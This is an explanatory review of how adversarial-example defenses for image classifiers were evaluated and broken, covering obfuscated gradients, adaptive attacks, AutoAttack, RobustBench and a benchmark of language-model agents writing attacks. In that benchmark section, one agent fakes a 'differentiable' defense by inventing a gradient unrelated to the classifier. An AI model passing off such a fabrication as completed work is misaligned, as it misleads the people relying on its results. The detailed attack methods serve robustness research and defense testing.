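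Mądry and colleagues' version of adversarial training passed every check for obfuscated gradients, and the new attacks did not substantially lower its accuracy. Cascade adversarial training, by Na and colleagues, also trains a network to give similar logits for an image and its attacked version. Na and colleagues had tested it with Carlini and Wagner's strong 2016 attack and reported only 16% accuracy, at a perturbation limit where Mądry's version kept more than 70%. Because their original test was sound, a re-evaluation was unlikely to lower their result much.

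The claimed scores were a poor guide to which defense was better. On CIFAR-10 at the usual perturbation limit, the claimed score was 80% for thermometer encoding with adversarial training and 46% for both PixelDefend and plain adversarial training. Under the new attacks, plain adversarial training scored highest at 47%, followed by thermometer encoding with adversarial training at 30% and PixelDefend at 9%.

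### Warning signs

Athalye and his co-authors list five results that suggest obfuscated gradients:

1. A one-step attack does better than an iterative one. The iterative attack should be stronger, so it has probably got stuck.
2. A black-box attack does better than a white-box one, although the white-box attacker has more information.
3. An attack with no distance limit does not reach 100% success. Such an attacker could replace the image altogether.
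4. Random sampling finds adversarial examples that the gradient attack missed. They suggest trying at least 100,000 points inside the limit for each image.
5. Raising the distance limit does not make the attack succeed more often.

Some designers had published such results without recognizing what they meant. Thermometer encoding kept 80% accuracy under its designers' white-box attack but only 67% on images made to fool an ordinary adversarially trained network. An attack with no distance limit fooled the weakest version of Defense-GAN on only 30% of images and the strongest on fewer than 5%.

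Every defense with obfuscated gradients that Athalye and his co-authors knew of showed at least one of these signs, but they did not claim that the signs would catch every case. Other researchers began to treat the absence of all five signs as proof that a defense did not have obfuscated gradients. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) criticize this practice in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, focusing on defenses that add random noise to the network. They argue that the five signs do not cover all obfuscated gradients.

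### Replies from the designers, and a mistake in the attack

Athalye and his co-authors showed their results to the defenses' designers, some of whom asked for qualifications. Ma and colleagues said that they had not intended their detector as a defense. Guo and colleagues said that quilting might hold up better against an attacker who did not know exactly how it worked, a weaker threat model than the white-box one.

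SAP's first author and Carlini later published a more serious correction, *Erratum Concerning the Obfuscated Gradients Attack on Stochastic Activation Pruning* (Dhillon and Carlini, 2020). SAP's designers averaged the network's output over several runs, but Carlini had left this out when he rebuilt the defense. Without the averaging, clean accuracy dropped, and to bring it back to about 83% he had to draw twice as many neurons in each layer as the designers prescribed, which made the defense less random and easier to attack. The 2018 attack did not work against a correct version, and SAP kept the accuracy its designers had claimed. Even after more than 10,000 steps, the attack reached its chosen wrong class on fewer than half the images.

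Dhillon and Carlini then looked for the warning signs and found that adversarial examples made on the same network without SAP reached the chosen class 70% of the time, more often than the white-box attack had. So they used BPDA, keeping the random pruning on the forward pass and leaving it out on the backward pass, and accuracy fell to 0.1%. The 2018 conclusion about SAP was right, but the published evidence for it was wrong for two years. They found the mistake only because both sides had released their code. They also warn that BPDA can easily make an attack weaker, because it uses an incorrect gradient.

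In the slides for his 2019 keynote, *Making and Measuring Progress in Adversarial Machine Learning*, Carlini said it was okay to make mistakes when evaluating a defense but not when evaluating an attack.

### The 2019 checklist

In February 2019, Carlini and colleagues turned the lessons from these failures into a checklist, *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*. Its nine authors included Athalye and people whose defenses he or Carlini had attacked. Papernot had designed defensive distillation, Goodfellow had worked on thermometer encoding, and Mądry and Dimitris Tsipras had worked on the version of adversarial training that withstood their attacks.

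The checklist starts with flaws that can completely invalidate a result, such as a vague threat model or the lack of an adaptive attack, then gives more specific tests. If doubling the number of steps makes an attack more successful, the attack stopped too early. The checklist also recommends trying attacks that use no gradients, including some that use only the model's final label. If these succeed where a gradient attack fails, the gradients are probably at fault. Randomized models are an exception, since the gradient-free attacks of the time did poorly against them too. Designers who train on one attack should test with others, a rule that would have helped with thermometer encoding.

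Under the checklist, designers should also report accuracy against an attacker who can choose a different attack for each image. Suppose one attack breaks images 1 to 40 out of 100, and another breaks images 31 to 70. A designer who reports the result of a single attack will report an accuracy of 60%. But an attacker who can use either attack on each image breaks 70 images, which leaves an accuracy of 30%.

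Attackers must stay within the threat model that the designers stated, so an adversarial example under a different distance measure may be a useful finding but does not break the defense. The checklist also asks designers to release their code and trained models. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner had spent five times as long rebuilding the ICLR defenses as attacking them.

Carlini and colleagues warn readers not to follow the checklist mechanically. A useless defense could pass every item, and some of the strongest defenses, including Mądry's, do not pass them all. In his keynote, Carlini used the phrase "cargo cult evaluations" for papers that only imitate a security test.

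Despite better advice, researchers still often use unverified implementations of attacks and give different attacks unequal amounts of computation, according to *Evaluating the Evaluators* by Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025). They built AttackBench to test the attacks themselves. It runs many implementations of gradient attacks under the same conditions and ranks them by how close each comes to the best result.

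## Thirteen defenses that had already been tested with adaptive attacks

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* asked designers to finish their defense before building an adaptive attack on it, and to build a new attack whenever they changed the defense. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues estimate that the share of defenses tested with adaptive attacks rose from close to zero in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They attacked thirteen recent defenses and got past all of them.

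### Which defenses, and how far they fell

Florian Tramèr, Carlini, Wieland Brendel and Mądry considered only papers accepted at ICLR, ICML or NeurIPS, three leading machine-learning conferences. Each defense had to illustrate a distinct idea, so if they expected two to fail for the same reason, they kept one. They published their results for every defense on the original list, so they did not drop any that held up. But they did not choose the defenses at random, so the fact that all thirteen failed can't be used to estimate how many published defenses would fail.

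They had code for all thirteen defenses, whereas Carlini and Wagner had lacked code for most of the ten detectors in 2017. The designers of twelve defenses confirmed that the new attacks worked, and the designers of the thirteenth did not reply.

"Nearly all" overstates how many designers had tried an adaptive attack, since Tramèr and colleagues themselves describe four of the thirteen papers as having none.

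The table lists the defenses whose claimed and re-measured accuracies are for the same perturbation limit. All figures are for CIFAR-10 under an ℓ∞ bound.

| Defense | What it does | Limit | Claimed | Re-measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k-winners-take-all, with adversarial training | Keeps only the largest outputs in each layer | 8/255 | 50.0% | 0.16% |
| Error-correcting codes | Combines many yes-or-no classifiers | 0.031 | 57% | Under 5% |
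| Ensemble diversity | Combines networks trained to differ from one another | 0.01 | 48.4% | 0% |
| Mixup inference, with adversarial training | Blends the image with other images | 8/255 | About 57% | 43.9% |
| ME-Net | Drops random pixels and reconstructs the image | 8/255 | 35% | 15% |
| ME-Net, with adversarial training | The same | 8/255 | 50% | 32% |
| Asymmetrical adversarial training, classifier plus detectors | Rejects images that a detector scores too low | 8/255 | 30% | 11% |
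| Asymmetrical adversarial training, detectors only | Uses the detectors' scores to classify | 8/255 | 55% | 37% |

For ME-Net, the claimed figures come from a rerun of the designers' attack, which agreed with their published results.

Mixup inference kept 43.9% accuracy, but the adversarially trained network inside it scored 42.5% on its own, so the blending added almost nothing. ME-Net seemed to have a little real robustness. When Tramèr and colleagues removed its image reconstruction and attacked only the network behind it, they could not get the accuracy below 10%, even though that network had not been adversarially trained.

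A detector by Roth and colleagues also allows a fair comparison, in this case of detection rates. Its designers reported that it caught 71.4% of adversarial examples on CIFAR-10, but it caught none of the new ones. EMPIR takes a majority vote among three networks that store their numbers at different precision. Its designers reported 13.5% accuracy at a limit of 0.1, and the new attack reduced accuracy to 1.5% at the smaller limit of 0.031. Every change allowed under the smaller limit is also allowed under the larger one, so accuracy at 0.1 cannot be higher than 1.5% on the same images.

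### k-winners-take-all

Most networks set a neuron's output to zero if it is negative and otherwise pass it on. Xiao and colleagues replaced this rule with k-winners-take-all, which keeps the k largest outputs in a layer and sets the rest to zero. Their strongest version kept a tenth of the outputs. A tiny change to the image can alter which outputs are among the largest, making the network's answer jump. Xiao and colleagues obfuscated the gradients on purpose, while earlier designers had mostly done so by accident. Tramèr and colleagues chose this defense because, if it worked, obfuscated gradients would not always be a flaw.

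For example, a layer might have two neurons, A and B, and keep only the larger output, setting the other to zero. The network's score is A minus B after this step, and it answers "dog" if the score is above zero. A is always 1.00, and B is 0.99 + x, where x is the change to one pixel on a scale from 0 to 1. In the original image, x is 0, so the layer keeps A and the score is 1.00. The gradient with respect to x is zero because B no longer affects the score. At x = 0.02, B is 1.01, so the layer keeps B instead, the score drops to −1.01 and the label flips. PGD never finds this point because it follows the gradient, which is zero at the original image.

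An attacker can instead compare the scores at two points a little further apart. At x = −0.03 the score is 1.00, and at x = +0.03 it is −1.02. Dividing the difference in scores by the distance between the points gives a slope of about −34, so the attacker knows to raise the pixel.

A real network has many such jumps in every direction, so one pair of points says little. The attacker needs an average over many random changes δ. If these come from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, a standard estimate is

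g(x) ≈ mean over δ of [ L(x + δ) − L(x − δ) ] · δ / (2σ²)

Each pair of points shifts the gradient estimate toward the point with the higher loss. The result approximates the gradient of the average loss around x, and this average is smooth even when the loss itself jumps. EOT uses the same idea, but the randomness it averages over comes from the defense instead of the attacker.

Tramèr and colleagues first ran ordinary PGD for 400 steps, ten times as many as the designers had used. The loss fluctuated erratically, and the attack seemed to find adversarial examples only by chance. They then plotted how the network's scores changed as they moved away from an image. Within a change of 0.1% of the pixel range, the scores stayed flat for a short distance, jumped to a new level and stayed flat again, so a gradient computed on one flat stretch can't be used to predict the scores on the next.

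For the final attack, they used 20,000 random points around the image at each of 100 PGD steps, or two million evaluations per image, with σ equal to 8/255. They describe the method as finite differences, as in the formula above, but the formula in their full write-up averages gradients at the nearby points instead of comparing losses. Accuracy fell from 13.1% to 0% for the ordinary version of the defense and from 50.0% to 0.16% for the adversarially trained one.

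Xiao and colleagues had also tested adversarial examples made on a separately trained copy of the network, which they considered the strongest black-box attack. Tramèr and colleagues disagree, because two networks with the same design can work quite differently inside. Even the best transfer attacks typically succeed less than half the time, so they can rarely disprove a claimed accuracy of 50% or lower. An attack that queries the defended network directly doesn't have this limitation.

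Adversarial training alone gives the same type of network more than 40% accuracy, so adding k-winners-take-all removed nearly all of the benefit. As with thermometer encoding, the network had trained against an attack that was too weak. The same thing probably happened to ME-Net, whose adversarially trained version also scored lower than adversarial training alone.

### An attack aimed at the wrong detector

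Yin and colleagues proposed a defense called asymmetrical adversarial training, which uses one detector per class. They trained the "cat" detector, for example, to give high scores to real cats and low scores to altered pictures of anything else. An ordinary classifier first labels the image, and the detector for that label then scores it. If the score is below a threshold, the defense rejects the image.

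Tramèr and colleagues thought at first that this defense would survive. It was built from standard networks and had no obvious reason to produce bad gradients. The designers had tested the detectors separately and then written an adaptive attack on the whole system. They had also shown that altering an image to raise a detector's score, with no limit on the size of the changes, produced recognizable pictures of the detector's class, as happens with other adversarially trained networks.

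To get a picture of a dog past this defense, an attacker has to make the classifier assign it a wrong class and make the detector for that same class accept it. The designers' attack first fooled the classifier, then maximized the highest score among all the detectors except the one for "dog", even if that score came from the detector for a different class than the classifier had chosen.

Suppose the classifier now labels the image "cat", the acceptance threshold is 0, and the "cat" and "deer" detectors give scores of −3 and 1. The attack concentrates on the "deer" score because it is higher. Raising it from 1 to 4 improves the attack's objective, but the "cat" detector still rejects the image. The attack has used part of its 8/255 allowance on a detector that the defense doesn't check for this image.

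Tramèr and colleagues fixed this by choosing the wrong class t in advance. Here z are the classifier's logits, hₜ is the detector for class t and κ is a small margin:

1. Increase zₜ − maxᵢ≠ₜ zᵢ until it exceeds κ, so that the classifier answers t.
2. Then increase hₜ, the only detector that matters for that answer.

They ran 100 PGD steps for each of the nine wrong classes and kept the best result for each image. With thresholds that reject 5% of natural images, accuracy fell from 30% to 11%.

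Yin and colleagues also proposed dropping the classifier and labelling each image with the class of its highest-scoring detector. Their attack on this version again maximized the highest score among the wrong classes. If "dog" starts at 5 and "cat" at 3, the attack can raise both by 3, improving its loss by 3 without changing the answer from "dog". An attack that raised a chosen wrong class relative to the others reduced accuracy from 55% to 37%, slightly below that of plain adversarial training.

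Tramèr and colleagues call a loss function consistent if a higher value always means a stronger attack. Neither of Yin and colleagues' loss functions was consistent, so even a perfect optimizer could have maximized them without fooling the defense, and more steps or random starts would not fix that. With obfuscated gradients, by contrast, the loss function is right but the optimizer can't maximize it.

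The new figures of 11% and 37% are still upper bounds. Doubling the steps to 200 and using ten random starts lowered them by only about one percentage point, and Tramèr and colleagues thought a much stronger attack was unlikely.

### Mistakes in self-evaluation

Some designers relied on many attacks that were nearly the same. Pang and colleagues, who designed ensemble diversity, tested it with PGD and two close relatives, running each for only ten steps. Tramèr and colleagues kept PGD and changed its settings:

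| Attack on ensemble diversity | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Designers' settings | 48% |
| Step size three times as large | 26% |
| Also 50 steps | 20% |
| Also 250 steps | 10% |
| Also three runs per image | 7% |

They then tried an attack that works in the opposite direction. It starts from a heavily altered image that the network already gets wrong and moves back toward the original while keeping the answer wrong. Repeating this on the remaining images reduced accuracy to 0%.

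Other designers reused an attack that had broken an earlier defense without adapting it to their own. ME-Net's designers used BPDA to get gradients through the image reconstruction, but did not average over the random choice of pixels to drop. Averaging 40 gradients at each step cut accuracy from 35% to 15%. Mixup inference's designers made several adversarial examples separately and averaged the finished images, though none had worked well on its own. Tramèr and colleagues got much better results by averaging the gradients at each step.

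Roth and colleagues did use EOT, but with an unsuitable goal. Their detector adds noise to an image and checks how much the logits change. PGD makes the network unusually confident in the wrong class, while attacks that look for the smallest change stop just across the boundary, where noise easily flips the label. The detector can recognize both. Tramèr and colleagues instead changed the attacked image until its logits matched those of a natural picture from another class. The detector caught only 17% of the resulting images, and none once the attack also used EOT.

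Complicated defenses led their designers to build complicated attacks. Hu and colleagues' detector rejects an image if noise changes the network's answer, or if an attack needs too many steps to change it. To evade their own detector, Hu and colleagues summed four loss terms, two of which needed BPDA, and used a version of PGD without the usual sign function. Tramèr and colleagues instead made a high-confidence adversarial example, then used binary search to move it back toward the original until it was close to the boundary but still withstood noise. Their attack reduced accuracy to below 1%, and the detector rejected none of the adversarial examples.

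They took a similar shortcut with a defense by Li and colleagues that combines three networks, four score terms and a detector. Only one of the terms had much influence on the answer, and PGD on that term alone brought the classifier's accuracy below 5%. The defense was also so random that it sometimes misclassified an unaltered digit, so submitting the same picture repeatedly would eventually fool it.

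Cross-entropy remained the default attack loss even for defenses it did not suit. A second defense by Pang and colleagues gives each class a fixed target point and labels an image by the nearest one. Its largest logit was near 0 and the others near −200, much like the inflated logits of defensive distillation. An attack that directly minimized the distance to a wrong class's target point reduced accuracy to less than 0.5%. The error-correcting codes defense had a related numerical problem, because its implementation applied a chain of exponentials and logarithms before the attack computed its gradient. Removing the unnecessary steps and switching to Carlini and Wagner's logit loss reduced accuracy from 57% to below 20%, and repeated attacks targeting each wrong class reduced it to under 5%.

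Several papers contained results that could not be right. The paper on error-correcting codes reported almost 40% accuracy when an attacker could change each pixel by up to 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. An attacker with that much freedom can turn every image into the same gray square, so no classifier can get more than about 10% right on ten equally common classes. The designers took their accuracy curve as evidence that their gradients were sound. Another paper, on a defense that compresses digit images, reported over 75% accuracy when an attacker could change 55 pixels, although changing 25 can be enough to make a person read a different digit. Once Tramèr and colleagues ran the attack through the compression step, the typical adversarial example needed 14.8 changed pixels, compared with 15 for an undefended network.

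The only defense outside image recognition detects altered speech recordings. It transcribes the first half of a recording on its own and checks whether the words match the same part of the full transcript. Its designers' attack sometimes failed even with no limit on how much it could change the recording, when it should always succeed. The corrected attack succeeded every time, with a median change of 46 on a scale of 65,536 steps, compared with 41 without the detector.

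Tramèr and colleagues broke the defenses almost entirely with existing techniques, so they concluded that the problem was how designers had tested them. They recommend starting with plain gradient descent on a consistent loss, running it through the whole defense where possible, and adding complexity only when the simple attack fails. If the loss is right but the gradients aren't useful, the attacker should try a method that doesn't need them. They also warn against copying their attacks, because for any given attack someone can build a weak defense that stops it.

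### Can adaptive attacks be automated?

Tramèr and colleagues argued that no automated tool, "no matter how sophisticated", could evaluate defenses comprehensively. They pointed to AutoAttack, a fixed suite of attacks whose designers had tested it on four of the same thirteen defenses. It only partly succeeded against two that the handmade attacks defeated completely. It also could not run directly on detectors.

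A language-model agent can read a defense's code, write an attack, run it and revise it based on the result. *AutoAdvExBench*, by Carlini, Rando and colleagues including Tramèr (2025), tested whether such agents could break published image defenses.

They began with 612,495 research papers and narrowed them down to 211 varied defenses with public code. They could not get most of the code to run within a few hours, often because it depended on outdated software, and ended up with 51 implementations from 46 papers. For comparison, they added 24 defenses from a Google self-study course, which had rewritten published methods to be short and easy to analyze.

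An agent may use the defense's paper and code, a working version of the classifier and 1,000 images. It has to return altered versions of the images, keeping the changes within the usual limit of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The benchmark counts a defense as broken if its accuracy on the altered images is less than half its clean accuracy.

Asking a model for an attack never worked, even after eight attempts. Letting the models see error messages and revise their code 30 times broke three defenses. Carlini and colleagues then built a four-stage agent that runs the classifier, makes it differentiable, tries FGSM and then extends this to PGD. How well the agent did depended heavily on its language model. The conference version of *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) added results for a newer model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, and for several agents combined.

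| Agent | Course exercises broken | Research defenses broken |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75% | 13% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 54% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
| Several agents combined | 87% | 37% |

With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the agent got 31 of the 51 research defenses to run and made 22 differentiable. FGSM worked on 13 and PGD on 11. Some failures came from software compatibility rather than attack design. None of the models tested in March 2025 broke any of the 16 defenses written for an old version of TensorFlow, because they kept calling functions missing from that version. But the agent also never found a fix when a network had obfuscated gradients that pointed the wrong way. In one case, it made a defense "differentiable" by inventing a gradient unrelated to the classifier.

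The benchmark also contains several of the defenses that Tramèr and colleagues had attacked by hand. An agent with Claude 3.5 Sonnet reduced the accuracy of k-winners-take-all from 85% to 2%. The best agent in those tests left the accuracy of error-correcting codes at 63%, and no agent lowered the accuracy of Pang and colleagues' target-point defense. Human attackers had reduced the accuracy of these two defenses to below 5% and 0.5%, respectively. The comparison is rough, since Carlini and colleagues may have used simplified versions of the defenses or different settings.

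A score of 100% is probably impossible. The benchmark includes Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training and several methods based on it, and no known attack halves the accuracy of a well-trained network of this kind. On the other hand, the models' training data may have included published attacks on some of the defenses. Carlini and colleagues doubt that this helped much, because giving an agent the relevant attack paper did not significantly raise its success rate.

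The 2025 results weaken the claim that adaptive attacks cannot be automated. In the first tests, an attempt cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defense, and some attempts succeeded on messy research code. The results don't show whether an agent can reliably diagnose a new defense, which was also the hard part for people. Neither version of the paper includes scores for 2026 models, and neither does the online table of runs, *Traces for Automatic Exploitation of Adversarial Example Defenses*, which in March 2026 still listed nothing newer than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Agents have since improved at related work. In *Claudini* (2026), they developed attacks on language models that outperformed existing methods, so the 2025 scores may well understate what current agents could do against image defenses.

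## AutoAttack and RobustBench

Researchers who followed the 2019 checklist for testing defenses still chose their own attacks and settings, so published scores remained hard to compare. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) proposed AutoAttack, which runs the same four attacks with the same settings on every model, leaving designers nothing to tune. Croce and Hein ran it on more than 50 published models and measured lower robust accuracy than originally reported for almost every one, in several cases by more than 30 points.

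Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein, both at the University of Tübingen, proposed AutoAttack as the minimum test for any new defense, without claiming that it was the strongest possible attack. Later in 2020, they and several colleagues launched RobustBench, which uses AutoAttack to rank models.

### The four attacks

The first two attacks use a new version of PGD. Ordinary PGD keeps its step size fixed, although the best size differs from model to model. Croce and Hein also found that its loss usually stops rising after a few steps, so running it for longer adds little. Their version, Auto-PGD (APGD), adjusts the step size according to its own progress:

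1. It starts with a step of twice the limit ε, which is enough to cross the whole allowed range. Each move combines three quarters of the new step with a quarter of the previous move.
2. It checks its progress at fixed points. In a 100-step attack, these come after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99.
3. It halves the step size if fewer than 75% of the steps since the last check raised the loss. It also does so if the best loss has not improved since then, unless it had just halved the step size.
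4. After halving the step size, it returns to the image with the highest loss so far and continues from there.

APGD lets the user choose only the number of steps. Croce and Hein compared it with six versions of PGD on 43 models, using cross-entropy as the loss, and APGD beat the best of the six on 32 models. Most of the exceptions were models with obfuscated gradients, where the largest fixed step did best. Croce and Hein suggest that steps this large amount to a kind of random search.

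AutoAttack begins with one 100-step run of APGD on the cross-entropy loss. Large logits make the gradient of this loss vanish, which weakens the attack, as had been seen with defensive distillation. A network by Atzmon and colleagues had a clean accuracy of 81.30% and still scored 79.67% under this attack. Almost every entry of its gradient was zero, and dividing its logits by a constant made PGD much more effective.

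For the second attack, Croce and Hein designed a loss that does not depend on the size of the logits, the difference of logits ratio (DLR). If z are the logits, y is the correct class, and z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the highest and third-highest logits, then

DLR(x, y) = −( z_y − maxᵢ≠y zᵢ ) / ( z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎ )

The top of the fraction is the correct class's lead over its strongest rival. Multiplying every logit by a positive number α multiplies both the top and the bottom by α, which cancels out. In the earlier example, the ordinary network gave "dog", "cat" and "truck" the logits 5, 2 and 1, and the distilled one gave them 500, 200 and 100:

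−(5 − 2) / (5 − 1) = −0.75

−(500 − 200) / (500 − 100) = −0.75

Adding the same number to every logit doesn't change the loss either, because the numerator and denominator are both differences between logits. The loss lies between −1 and 0 while the classifier is right and becomes positive once it is wrong. Carlini and Wagner's logit loss also avoids the softmax, but it would go from −3 to −300 in this example. Across the models tested, Carlini and Wagner's loss ranged from 21 points worse than DLR to at most 5 points better.

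AutoAttack uses a targeted form of DLR, which pushes the image toward a chosen wrong class t:

−( z_y − z_t ) / ( z₍₁₎ − (z₍₃₎ + z₍₄₎)/2 )

The denominator includes the fourth-highest logit because, with the original denominator, the loss would be −1 for every correctly classified image whose target class t has the third-highest logit, and the attack would have no gradient to follow. The attack makes nine runs of 100 steps, one for each of the nine wrong classes with the highest logits. On one network by Kim and Wang, the untargeted version with five random starts left an accuracy of 48.41%, and the targeted version left 35.93%.

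The third attack, FAB, searches for the smallest change that causes a misclassification. At each step, it treats the boundary between the correct class and one wrong class as flat and moves the image toward that boundary. It repeats the search for nine wrong classes. AutoAttack counts a result as a success if the change is within the limit.

The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients. It changes randomly placed square patches of the image and keeps a change only if it moves the classifier's output scores closer to a misclassification. It can query the model up to 5,000 times per image.

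### Counting the survivors

AutoAttack runs its four attacks in order and gives each one only the images that the earlier attacks failed to break. As an example in the RobustBench software instructions, Croce and colleagues run two of the attacks against a model by Carmon and colleagues, using 50 CIFAR-10 images.

| Stage | Images fooled | Images still correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | – | 46 of 50 | 92% |
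| APGD with cross-entropy | 19 of 46 | 27 | 54% |
| APGD with DLR | 1 of 27 | 26 | 52% |

The percentages refer to all 50 images, including the four that the model misclassified before any attack. A basic PGD attack from another library had left accuracy at 58%.

This model scores 59.53% under the full AutoAttack on all 10,000 test images. That is higher than 52%, even though the full attack is stronger, because a score from only 50 images can easily be seven points off.

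The second attack adds little in this example, but on other models it finds most of the adversarial examples. The table shows the accuracy that remained after each attack when Croce and Hein ran it alone on the full CIFAR-10 test set.

| Defense | Claimed | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, targeted DLR | FAB | Square | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training (Mądry and colleagues) | 47.04% | 44.75% | 44.28% | 44.75% | 53.10% | 44.04% |
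| Target point for each class (Pang and colleagues) | 31.4% | 89.48% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 35.82% | 0.00% |
| Jacobian regularization (Chan and colleagues) | 15.5% | 2.06% | 0.53% | 58.13% | 71.43% | 0.26% |
| k-winners-take-all, with adversarial training (Xiao and colleagues) | 52.4% | 39.99% | 32.34% | 79.28% | 20.44% | 18.50% |

Cross-entropy, FAB and Square Attack each fell more than 50 points short of the best single attack on at least one model. Targeted DLR's largest shortfall was under 12 points, on the k-winners-take-all model, whose discontinuities make gradients useless. Square Attack did best on that model because it doesn't use gradients. It was also the best single attack on all nine networks for handwritten digits.

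### Re-measuring published defenses

Croce and Hein collected models from 35 papers, mostly published at leading conferences from 2018 to 2020. They used the designers' own trained networks where they could get them and retrained a few from published code. Some designers did not reply or could not provide a model, so some defenses are missing from the results.

AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the designers had reported for 48 of 49 deterministic models. The score fell by more than 10 points for 13 models and by more than 30 for eight. The exception was a model by Qin and colleagues, whose designers had attacked it with 180 restarts of a 200-step PGD variant. AutoAttack came within 0.03 points of their result with far less computation.

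The drops fall into two groups. Of the 25 CIFAR-10 models that Croce and Hein tested at the usual 8/255, 16 lost less than 6 points and the other nine lost between 11 and 40. Most models in the first group use some form of adversarial training, and their designers had run a reasonable attack that was slightly too weak. Only the errors in the second group are large enough to make a useless defense look good, but even a three-point error matters when papers claim improvements of one or two points.

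The five highest claims among these 25 models show what this did to the order.

| Model | Claimed | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and Xu | 68.7% | 36.45% |
| Wang and Zhang, second model | 66.9% | 26.93% |
| Carmon and colleagues | 62.5% | 59.53% |
| Zhang and Wang | 60.6% | 36.64% |
| Wang and Zhang, first model | 58.6% | 29.35% |

Four of the five ended up below Mądry and colleagues' 44.04%, although their published scores had all been more than ten points above it. Published scores were therefore probably a poor guide to choosing a method in early 2020.

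Croce and Hein also tested nine randomized models. They averaged 20 gradients at each step, as in EOT, and dropped FAB because its adversarial examples lie so close to the boundary that a little randomness can make them fail. All nine scores fell, seven of them by more than 10 points. For ME-Net with adversarial training, they measured 26.3% robust accuracy, lower than the 32% from the handmade attack by Tramèr and colleagues. On k-winners-take-all, the handmade attack was far stronger, reducing accuracy to 0.16% on a similar network.

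These results support AutoAttack as a minimum test. Its fixed procedure, which was not tailored to any defense, was better than nearly all of the defense designers' own evaluations, but an attacker who studied a particular defense could still do better.

### Who may enter RobustBench

Croce and colleagues describe problems with earlier attempts at a common ranking. Two NeurIPS competitions had deadlines, so they captured only the best defenses at the time. The DEEPSEC benchmark averaged results over several attacks instead of reporting the worst result. RobustML, a website for collecting claims and attacks, ran no attacks of its own and relied on volunteers, who submitted too few evaluations.

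RobustBench's organizers run AutoAttack on each submitted model themselves. They accept only models that meet three conditions.

A submitted model must in general have nonzero gradients. Models that round or encode their input, such as those with thermometer encoding, have zero gradients, which gradient attacks can't use. An attacker can get around this with BPDA, which substitutes a differentiable function for the rounding or encoding step, but a suitable substitute has to be chosen for each defense, which is hard to standardize. The organizers also knew of no competitive defense that relied on zero gradients alone.

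A model submitted to RobustBench must give the same output every time it sees the same input. Randomness makes gradients noisy, and averaging them does not always make the attack strong enough. Randomness also makes the score ambiguous, since a model may label the same image correctly on one run and wrongly on the next.

RobustBench excludes defenses that run an optimization loop while classifying an image, such as Defense-GAN. Computing gradients through such a loop is very difficult or takes a great deal of computation, and attackers usually have to combine several losses by hand.

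The three conditions correspond roughly to the shattered, stochastic and vanishing gradients behind the failed ICLR 2018 defenses. They also exclude some legitimate methods. Croce and colleagues acknowledge that randomness can improve robustness and that some mathematical guarantees depend on it. They preferred a reliable ranking of fewer models to one open to all, and promised to lift the restrictions if good standard tests for the excluded types appeared. Until then, researchers who want to be ranked have a reason to work on the kinds of model that AutoAttack can measure.

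Each entry also needs a public paper, and its designers have to give the organizers the trained weights. The organizers may temporarily list a model as unverified based on the designers' own AutoAttack result.

### The "best known" column and the warning flag

Designers can adapt to a fixed test, knowingly or not, so RobustBench also lists the best known robust accuracy next to the AutoAttack result and lets anyone submit a stronger attack on a listed model. The two figures were almost the same for the top models of 2021. The leader had 66.58% under AutoAttack and 66.56% after its designers added another attack. The gap was much larger for some later entries, which are discussed in a separate section below.

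AutoAttack also warns the user that its result may be wrong if Square Attack lowers the accuracy by more than 0.2 percentage points after the three gradient-based attacks have finished. This check automates one of the 2018 warning signs.

Croce and colleagues added the warning because of k-winners-take-all, which had passed the three admission rules. After the gradient attacks, Square Attack had lowered the model's accuracy by more than 10 points, to 18.50%. Running Square Attack 30 times from different random starts lowered it to 7.40%. This was the only model on the leaderboard with a warning when they wrote their paper. The check depends on Square Attack succeeding, so no warning appears if a defense stops all four attacks.

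The organizers became a little more cautious about what a standard test can do. On the first version of the website, they argued that one could estimate robustness accurately "without adaptive attacks", given the restrictions on models. In the later software instructions, they changed this to "mostly" without them. Croce and colleagues thank their conference reviewers for suggesting a more balanced discussion of the subject.

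### A collection of models to attack

Along with the ranking, the organizers released the trained models, more than 80 by 2021. Researchers can download one with two lines of code, so they no longer have to rebuild these defenses before testing attacks on them.

The collection also improved the testing of attacks. Researchers had usually tried new attacks on just two well-known defenses, Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training and its variant TRADES. The best attacks on Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 model differed by only 0.03 points, and Croce and colleagues suspected that some had overfit to these two defenses. Having dozens of models makes it easier to tell a better attack from one that happens to suit a single network.

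Having many models in one format also let Croce and colleagues study properties that the ranking leaves out. Robust accuracy varied widely between classes and was particularly low for "deer" under the ℓ∞ limit. More robust models generally had smaller relative differences between classes, but some training methods increased them. Most of the ℓ∞ models were also underconfident, meaning they were right more often than their predicted probabilities implied.

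### What one common test made visible

RobustBench's *A standardized benchmark for adversarial robustness*, from late 2020, ranks 46 entries for CIFAR-10 at a perturbation limit of 8/255. The top model had a robust accuracy of 65.87%, and four defenses were at or near zero.

| Model | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Top entry, October 2020 | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| Adversarial training (Mądry and colleagues) | 87.14% | 44.04% |
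| Manifold regularization | 90.84% | 1.35% |
| Restricting the hidden space | 89.16% | 0.28% |
| Jacobian regularization | 93.79% | 0.26% |
| ClusTR | 91.03% | 0.00% |
| Ordinary network, no defense | 94.78% | 0.00% |

The papers on the second and third of these four defenses, published at leading conferences in 2019 and 2020, had reported 32.32% and 15.5% under their own attacks. Each paper described a partly successful defense, but under the same test all four defenses were hard to distinguish from an undefended network, and their clean accuracy was lower.

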